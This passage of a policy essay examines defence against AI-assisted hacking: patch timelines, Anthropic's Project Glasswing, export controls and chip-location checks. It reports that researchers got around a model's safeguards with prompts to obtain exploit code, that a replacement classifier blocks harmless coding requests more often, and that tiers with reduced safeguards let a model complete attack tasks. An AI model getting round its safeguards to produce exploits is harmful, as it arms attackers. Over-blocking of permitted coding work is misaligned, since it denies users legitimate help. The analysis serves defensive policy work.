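Here, i is the money spent on computing, f_h gives the number of operations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance, p, that a developer can get from them. Both functions rise over time as chips become cheaper and training methods improve. As a result, a given level of performance costs less to reach (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a new ability first, and by the time others get it, the leaders have moved further ahead.

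The cost of matching an AI model's performance can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which the computing needed to reach a given score halved every nine months. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. If both trends held for a model that cost $100 million to train, somebody could match it three years later for about $2.2 million. Language models may follow a different trend.

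An attacker doesn't need to train a model if someone else publishes the weights, a route that Pilz and colleagues treat separately. The time defenders have to prepare therefore depends less on attackers' budgets than on when a few well-funded developers, such as Z.AI and Moonshot AI, release their models' weights.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't permanently keep a given AI ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, away from attackers. She compares the problem to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, so inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner would accept limited efforts to delay an ability's spread, as long as defenders used the delay to prepare.

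Her buffer begins when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. Better forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer without delaying a release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm from abilities that have already spread, because limiting the spread of abilities becomes harder as more developers build advanced models.

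Toner acknowledges that this may not work, because new techniques could suddenly make already-downloaded models better at hacking, and infrastructure companies may find their security practices very hard to change. She also wrote about lags of "months or years" between closed models and their open equivalents. The measured lag in hacking is four to seven months, at the short end of that range.

### What four to seven months allows

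With Mythos Preview, defenders had a little under five months to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model on 7 April 2026, and at the end of August Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

In that time, someone had to find each flaw, write a patch (the code that repairs it) and get users to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Researchers conventionally give a software maker up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. Installation adds more time. Figures from before Mythos Preview show that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

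The table shows the estimated number of machines that would still be vulnerable when attackers got the model, if defenders found the flaw on the first day and half of the remaining vulnerable machines received the patch every 55 days.

| Time to write the patch | Still vulnerable after four months | Still vulnerable after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26% | 8% |
| 45 days | 38% | 12% |
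| 90 days | 67% | 21% |

Writing a patch in 14 days instead of 90 helps almost as much as having three more months before the next open-weight release. Software makers can therefore do a good deal to protect people even if nobody can delay that release.

The estimates are probably too optimistic for most organisations. The 55-day figure covers flaws that attackers were already using, which a sensible company fixes first. Some machines never receive updates, and defenders keep finding new flaws throughout the period, so many patches start late. Software that updates itself, such as a web browser, can do much better than the table suggests.

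### Protecting weights and delaying their release

If someone steals a closed model, defenders lose their remaining time to prepare for misuse by the thief, and they may not know it. Besides limiting outgoing data, developers can make theft harder by keeping few copies of the weights and restricting which staff and machines can access them.

Good security gives defenders time to prepare only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after five months, even perfect security gives them just five months. That may still be very valuable, particularly against a foreign intelligence service that would otherwise have the model from the start.

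Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, mainly to assess the model. At the rate assumed in the table, two more weeks would reduce the number of machines still missing an available patch by about 16%. But the delay didn't help with flaws that defenders didn't know about, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to patch on average.

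Before GLM-5.3's weights came out, attackers could already have used the model through Z.AI's hosted service, but Z.AI would have received their prompts. This helps defenders only if the provider acts on the prompts. When Epoch AI's researchers later used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, no provider stopped them.

### Project Glasswing and the June restrictions

Differential access means giving vetted defenders a powerful capability earlier or more fully than others. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, is the largest test so far. Its first partners included companies whose software many other organisations depend on, such as Amazon Web Services. In June, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

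The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. By October the reported total was at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to Anthropic's figure in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The article does not give the number that partners fixed.

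On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Claude Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed and was for a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered such a model too dangerous for the public.

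Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees too.

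The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. If so, attackers could get these capabilities elsewhere even with Fable 5 restricted.

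This account comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. The government also had some reason to worry about what the researchers' method might lead to. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although nobody had found one for Fable 5.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

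For American defenders with access to Mythos 5, the interruption lasted two weeks, about a tenth of the time between the release of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Foreign partners waited longer. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so defenders probably lost less than those dates suggest. But the order was a poor way to gain time to prepare, because it took the strongest model away from defenders as well as possible attackers.

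The Knight First Amendment Institute published a broader argument against such measures. Controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation, and the controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium. Model weights are files that people can copy, so a government would have to be much more intrusive to control them for long. This argument is good against permanent restrictions but weaker against a company holding back its own model for a few months.

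### Smaller defenders

Differential access can disadvantage small organisations. A programme for 200 partners favours large companies that already have security teams, and Z.AI has argued that small teams and volunteer programmers need advanced tools too. If attackers get a similar model before these smaller groups do, the restriction will have protected the strongest defenders while the others still have to catch up.

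Anthropic replies that its partners' work protects everyone who uses their software. This is largely true of a dental practice, which would have little use for a model that searches code. It needs Microsoft to fix Windows and its own computers to install the update. The reply is less convincing for a small company with its own website code, or for volunteers who maintain a program that thousands of businesses use.

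Many defenders could have started with models already public. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning service, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code, without having to persuade a volunteer to fix it. Mozilla had also found serious flaws with public models before it received Mythos Preview.

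Anthropic has also widened access in stages. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. Since October, organisations have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with reduced safeguards:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware.
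- **Red Team Access** also allows authorised attacks on a client's systems to test their security.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest safeguards and is for a limited set of organisations with permission to test safety systems.

The Hacker News reports that, in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards at all. At that level, the main protection against misuse is Anthropic's check on who the customer is, so an attacker who steals an approved company's login could gain a great deal.

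An organisation also has to apply before it needs help, because a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for someone to review its application.

StateScoop reports that Anthropic offers smaller state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US training and up to $100,000 each in credits for its public models. A town with no security staff may benefit more from the training, because finding more flaws helps little if nobody can fix them.

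### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

AI can also write patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 68%, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The challenge ended in August 2025, so newer models can probably do better.

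The competition didn't measure how long people take to approve and install a patch. The organisers also knew which flaws they had planted, whereas maintainers of real software first have to work out whether a report is correct. The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode in which AI-written patches introduced new problems, so someone still has to review them.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox received between 20 and 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the flaws, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Its published examples include flaws that had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years.

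Mozilla built much of its system before it had Mythos Preview. After fixing a first set of flaws that Anthropic had sent in February, its engineers wrote software that directs a model to one file at a time, tells it that the file contains a flaw, and prompts it to write a test that proves the flaw exists. Earlier attempts with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false reports. Requiring a working test mostly solved that problem, because the software could discard any claim it couldn't reproduce.

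The engineers first ran this system with Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to a better model when one became available. They had also connected it to their existing process for removing duplicates, assigning repairs and shipping updates. This preparation probably explains much of their speed in April. An organisation that waits for a new model before building such a system will spend part of its preparation time on work it could have done earlier.

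More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which few open-source projects could match. Mozilla also controls its browser from the source code to the update that reaches the user, so it doesn't need another company to accept a patch.

Some of the best protection came from older work that removed a whole class of flaws. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, by altering basic objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla changed the design to make those objects unalterable by default, rather than repairing each case separately. In 2026 its engineers saw the models try this method many times and fail.

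Even so, Epoch AI's autumn tests with GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, but an attacker needs only a few that work together. Despite ample funding and early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla had not made Firefox safe from a model that anyone could download five months later.

### The queue of unpatched flaws

Open-source software is a harder problem because the people who find the flaws usually can't fix them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws by late May. Security firms then had to reproduce them. Reviewers checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

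Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the position on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the same figures for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
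| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November queue, even if no new reports arrived. The actual patching rate may have been somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to find the fix itself.

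A lower figure, 217 repairs, has had more attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project had led to only that many in seven months. The number comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the security company VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck had itself found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many.

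The dashboard's 629 is probably the better estimate of repairs to open-source software, because the ledger gives details only after a flaw's disclosure period has ended. But nobody outside Anthropic can fully check that figure. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's published lists didn't agree with each other. Neither count includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 in Firefox.

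In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also criticised the company for withholding details and asking people to trust it. He rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Independent evidence of its lead is stronger for building exploits and carrying out long attacks. AISI, for instance, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

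Counting flaws also exaggerates how much work is urgent. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports weren't security flaws. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Reviewing such reports leaves maintainers less time for the few that matter.

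Only two of the 442 flaws VulnCheck tracked are known to have been exploited. This could mean most of them are of little use to attackers, or that the repairs came in time. The number is too small, and the period too short, to tell which. Still, the low count is some reason for defenders to start with flaws in software that faces the internet and controls something valuable, rather than repair flaws in the order a model finds them.

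The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, which is one sign that delay is dangerous. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own results, but others are probably flaws that somebody else found first, and an attacker with a similar model could find them too.

### From a patch to a protected machine

Publishing a patch also starts a race between organisations installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw, as the Firefox tests showed. Before Mythos Preview, attackers took about five days to begin exploiting a newly disclosed critical flaw. If organisations install patches at a rate that protects half of their machines in 55 days, about 94% are still vulnerable after five days. GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours for Firefox, so organisations now have less time to install patches for at least some software.

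Fixing more flaws therefore creates more work for the people who install updates. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing. Browsers can update automatically, but a hospital may have to test each update, find a time when it can safely turn the system off, and wait for a device manufacturer to approve the change.

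Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that encrypts internet connections on billions of devices. The flaw allowed an attacker to create a fake bank website that would look genuine to a visitor. The wolfSSL developers have patched it, but each manufacturer that uses wolfSSL has to put the new version into its own product, and the product's owner has to install it. Some of those devices will be in use long after attackers have a model that can build the same exploit.

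In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-assisted hacking. Many of the organisations most at risk were already struggling to follow ordinary security advice. Regional water and power companies often have small technical teams and equipment they can't easily replace or switch off. Hospitals have similar problems, and ransomware groups know they can't stay offline for long.

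These organisations need protection that works even when a patch is late. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. A hospital can also keep old equipment off the internet and on a separate part of its network, so that an attacker who steals an office password can't reach a patient monitor. These measures don't require an advanced model, but they do require money and staff.

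Toner proposes a large programme to teach infrastructure companies about the attacks they are likely to face and help them change their practices. She presents this as a sketch, since she isn't a security specialist. She also suggests planning for recovery from major attacks. A water company that has practised running its pumps by hand can keep supplying customers while it rebuilds its computers, regardless of which model the attacker used or where it ran.

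## Controls on who obtains and rents AI chips

Governments can also try to keep attackers from getting the chips they need to run a model. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries. In November 2026 it also began restricting how much computing power those countries' companies can rent abroad. Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips end up.

How much these rules help depends on the attacker. A criminal may need only one eight-chip server. A well-funded group might hide several hundred chips in ordinary offices, and a state can run thousands in its own data centre. Most of the rules are meant to slow the training of advanced models, so their limits are far above what a criminal needs.

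### Why chips are easier to control than models

In 2024, Girish Sastry and co-authors set out the main argument for governing computing power, which Ansari summarises as being that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, and officials can count chips and operations to estimate what a developer could build. Models and training methods are much harder to keep from people, because anyone who has one can copy it.

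The concentrated supply chain also makes AI chips easier to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. Tracking new chips at these factories would be much easier than finding chips that have already been sold.

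The argument is weaker for inference. One server draws about as much power as a home car charger, so it is hard to detect. Counting operations doesn't help much either, because a year of attacks takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the model. But the attacker has to buy, rent or steal the chips, so a seller's ability to refuse still matters.

### US export controls and sales to China

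Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets one. Its rules refer to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most of the chip rules also cover Macau.

The US government has relaxed these controls for some chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed these sales case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The main conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, are that the exporter must certify that enough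 chips remain for American customers, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and guard against misuse by the buyer or its remote users. Chips that enter the United States for testing face a 25% tariff.

The United States allows some sales to China of the H200, which is the chip in the standard server for GLM-5.2 and therefore hardware that an attacker would want. A criminal is unlikely to apply for a licence but could buy from a reseller, and a state could use chips that a licensed company already owns.

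Congress may tighten the rules for newer chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Lawmakers plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chinese government objects to the bills. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

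A Blackwell ban would make some attacks slower without preventing them, since GLM-5.3 runs well on H200s. Export controls also do nothing about an attacker who buys a server inside the United States.

The controls might help defenders more by delaying new open-weight models. Z.AI and Moonshot AI train the strongest ones, so a chip shortage in China could delay the next one and give defenders more time to prepare. But AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, while controls were in force. The lag might have been shorter without them, but nobody has a good way to measure the difference.

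### Smuggling and overseas subsidiaries

Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025.

At $27,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,900 chips, enough for 740 eight-chip servers. The number would be lower if the smugglers valued the chips at black-market prices. A criminal who wanted one server would still need only a small fraction of the chips that this one network handled, about one in 740 at the $27,000 price.

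The total is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but even 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers at eight chips each.

Chinese companies also obtained chips through subsidiaries in other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which left doubt about whether overseas subsidiaries still needed licences. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites a single anonymous industry source, who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies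 abroad in the meantime. The buyers may have thought these purchases were legal.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covers these subsidiaries, wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But it did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already had, or bar suppliers from servicing those chips.

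### Checking where a chip is

Export controls work only if someone can find out where a chip goes after the sale. Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to trace chips or to detect a shipment that passes through a third country.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may also add to the defence bill, is meant to fill this gap. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could comply with it through inspections of the buyer's premises, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

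The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

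distance in kilometres ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The real distance is usually shorter than this limit, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. To place a chip in a particular country, the checker needs a server nearby or several servers whose limits overlap there. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another device near the server.

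The chip industry questions whether such a system would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a member of Congress and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is useful but not conclusive.

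The bill may also allow checks that are too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version from March under which "periodic on-site audits" could be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. With advance notice, a buyer who had diverted some chips could also borrow others for the inspection, unless inspectors checked serial numbers.

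Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement on exported chips. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

Location checks would be most useful against a group that builds a hidden cluster from smuggled chips, because many missing or misplaced chips could lead investigators to the same seller. They would not expose a criminal who runs a server at its approved address, since they show where a chip is but not how it is used. A state could also use licensed chips at an approved site, or refuse to let anyone check.

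### Rules for renting chips

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

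*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

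The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is broadly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200:

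- **One H200:** 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- **The limit:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A thousand attack agents would need about 752 H200s, by the earlier estimate based on Nvidia's tests, which is just under the limit. A single eight-chip server would use about 1% of the limit. BIS chose a limit suited to its main concern, Chinese companies training and running advanced models at large scale.

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that share work and data as one system. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

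The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to the chips directly, whereas the BIS rule works through the export and transfer of the hardware.

Both measures depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a seller to verify a customer's identity. Ansari says such checks could cover a company's real owners, its key staff and its reasons for renting the chips. They may expose a Chinese company that uses a subsidiary to hide its ownership, but would be less effective against a criminal with a clean record and a plausible business. The man behind BOSSAI worked from Taiwan, which is not in Country Group D:5, so a check on foreign ownership would have given a cloud firm no reason to turn him away.

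Restricting rentals may also make some attackers harder to detect. A Chinese group that rents chips in Malaysia leaves payment and usage records with a company that may cooperate with American investigators. If the group moves to hardware in China, that company no longer collects those records. This resembles Gomes's broader argument that restrictions can push activity towards places with less oversight. The loss of these records may matter little, however, if data centre operators rarely recognise misuse.

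### Chip registries and resale

A registry of who owns each AI chip would make it easier for investigators to trace smuggled ones. It would list each chip's serial number from the factory onward, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors could compare the registry with the chips they found in a data centre. Ansari cites a proposed worldwide system for pausing AI development that would use such a registry, but the largest existing controls rely mainly on licences and company records.

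Some resale rules already exist. Under the November rule, the licence requirement still applies when a chip changes hands or is put to a different use, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The seller of a used server could therefore break the law by supplying a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the limit. But someone has to notice the sale, and BIS has no complete list of chips to check it against.

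A registry would help most if it covered small sales. An attacker might buy a used server from a bankrupt company, whose administrators have little reason to ask what the buyer will do with it. If they had to report the sale, investigators who later linked an attack to the buyer's address could learn that a suitable server was there. The record alone would not reveal the attack.

It would also be hard to begin, because officials would have to find the owners of chips sold years ago, and people with smuggled hardware would not come forward. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which would leave investigators no invoices or payments to follow. States might also refuse to list chips in military data centres, or buy extra ones before a treaty took effect.

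### A treaty limit of 16 chips

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement that sets a much lower limit than any in current law. It would require countries to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored data centre. It would also ban training runs above a set size and restrict research that could make the ban less effective. Countries would check each other's compliance.

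The table compares this limit with two others. The first comes from a US executive order that required cloud firms to report very large clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The conversions use Nvidia's 16-bit speed for the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

| Rule or proposal | Limit | Approximate number of H200s | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
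| Revoked US reporting rule | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | 100,000 | 12,600 |
| US rule on remote access | 12 million TPP | 760 | 95 |
| MIRI draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16 | More than 2 |

Even the MIRI limit would not cover an attacker with one or two H200 servers. It would cover some newer machines, such as a server with eight Nvidia B200s, which are each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and together count as roughly 18 H100-equivalents. But an attacker could run GLM-5.2 on slower chips. Eight of Nvidia's 80 GB A100s, which date from 2020, have enough memory for a 4-bit copy of the model and count as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

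The limit is better suited to restricting training. At the highest speed Nvidia advertises, 16 H100s would need more than three years to repeat the main stage of GLM-5's training. Real training is slower, so a developer would probably give up or use a larger cluster that inspectors could find.

Barnett's paper starts from the MIRI draft and examines what could make such an agreement impossible. One danger is that training methods keep improving. Estimates cited in the paper suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, 16 H100s could train a model as good as GLM-5 in about six weeks after three years of progress. At the high end, they could do it in about three weeks after one year. These calculations are rough, but this kind of progress is why the agreement would restrict research as well as hardware.

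Developers might also train a model across many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the total memory in an unmonitored cluster. A memory limit could also be better than a speed limit at stopping people from running large models. GLM-5.2's 4-bit version takes up about 465 GB, so it would not fit in a cluster limited to 400 GB, however fast the chips were. Attackers could still use smaller models or compress large ones further, and the limit would affect everyone else who needs that much memory.

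The agreement would allow people to keep running existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Stopping an attacker who uses GLM-5.3 is therefore not its main purpose. Barnett is concerned about a future model that could cause catastrophic harm or help build one that could. If a developer released the weights of such a model, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and that the model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no country could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

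This is a strong reason to prevent the most dangerous models from being built, if governments agree they are that dangerous. It helps much less in defending hospitals and software companies from models that anyone can already download.

Barnett also recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud firms instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centres where governments can track them. Some would-be owners would then become customers of a compute provider, which could examine their accounts and cut them off. This is the proposal most relevant to a criminal who wants one server, though it would not recover servers that criminals already have.

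### Objections to controlling chips

Chips already in use are the most immediate problem. Neither export controls nor the Chip Security Act would take back a server bought last year, which an attacker can keep using for as long as it works. Old chips also remain useful. In China, the price of A100 servers rose five years after the chip came out. Controls on new sales would therefore take years to reduce the number of machines available to attackers, although they could slow the growth in that number sooner.

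Chinese companies also make AI chips, and a US location check can't cover those chips. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in other countries, but it doesn't make it harder to have them made in China. Weaker chips are a smaller handicap for inference than for training, because an attack that takes six hours on Nvidia hardware may still succeed if it takes twelve. Gomes quotes a warning from Sastry and co-authors that people who can't get the best chips have a reason to use more of the weaker ones.

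Consumer hardware is even harder to control. A gaming graphics card can run a small model that writes phishing messages, and the Toronto worm's model needed just one A100. A rule strict enough to cover these machines would affect millions of gamers, students and small businesses. Barnett accepts that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Attackers can also bypass purchase rules altogether by hijacking servers.

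Restrictions on buying AI chips also place a heavy burden on lawful users. Research cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. A university elsewhere that could not buy its own server would have to send its data abroad. Renting eight chips for eight months can cost as much as buying them, so frequent users would pay considerably more to rent over a server's life. Gomes suggests combining restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That would reduce the cost but still leave the university dependent on a company that could close its account.

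Supporters of chip controls can reply that a measure can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. In April 2026, a B300 server cost nearly twice as much in China as in the United States, partly because of export controls. An attacker with $10 million could buy 18 servers at the American price but only ten at the Chinese price. BOSSAI's local models were also short of computing power, though nobody has linked that shortage to export controls.

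Chip controls work best against a group with a hidden cluster, because fewer chips mean fewer agents and a large illegal purchase involves more people who might report it. They work less well against a criminal who expects to steal millions and can afford to pay double for one server. They constrain a state even less, since 10,000 agents would need less than 0.4% of the H200s that Chinese customers ordered for 2026.

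## Monitoring built into chips and data centres

Export rules govern who can buy a chip, and location checks would show where it is, but neither shows what it is being used for. Some researchers want to build that ability into the hardware through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or server that report on or limit its use, even against its owner's wishes. This is the only kind of proposal that would restore monitoring on a machine an attacker owns. However, most of the research is about detecting people who train new models, and an attacker with a copy of GLM-5.3 doesn't need to train one.

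### Tenants and operators

How far anyone can trust a chip's reports depends on who controls the machine. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes between a tenant and an operator. A tenant rents processors from a cloud firm and controls only the software running on them. The cloud firm still controls the underlying operating system and hardware, so it can read the chip's measurements of its own power and memory use without relying on the tenant.

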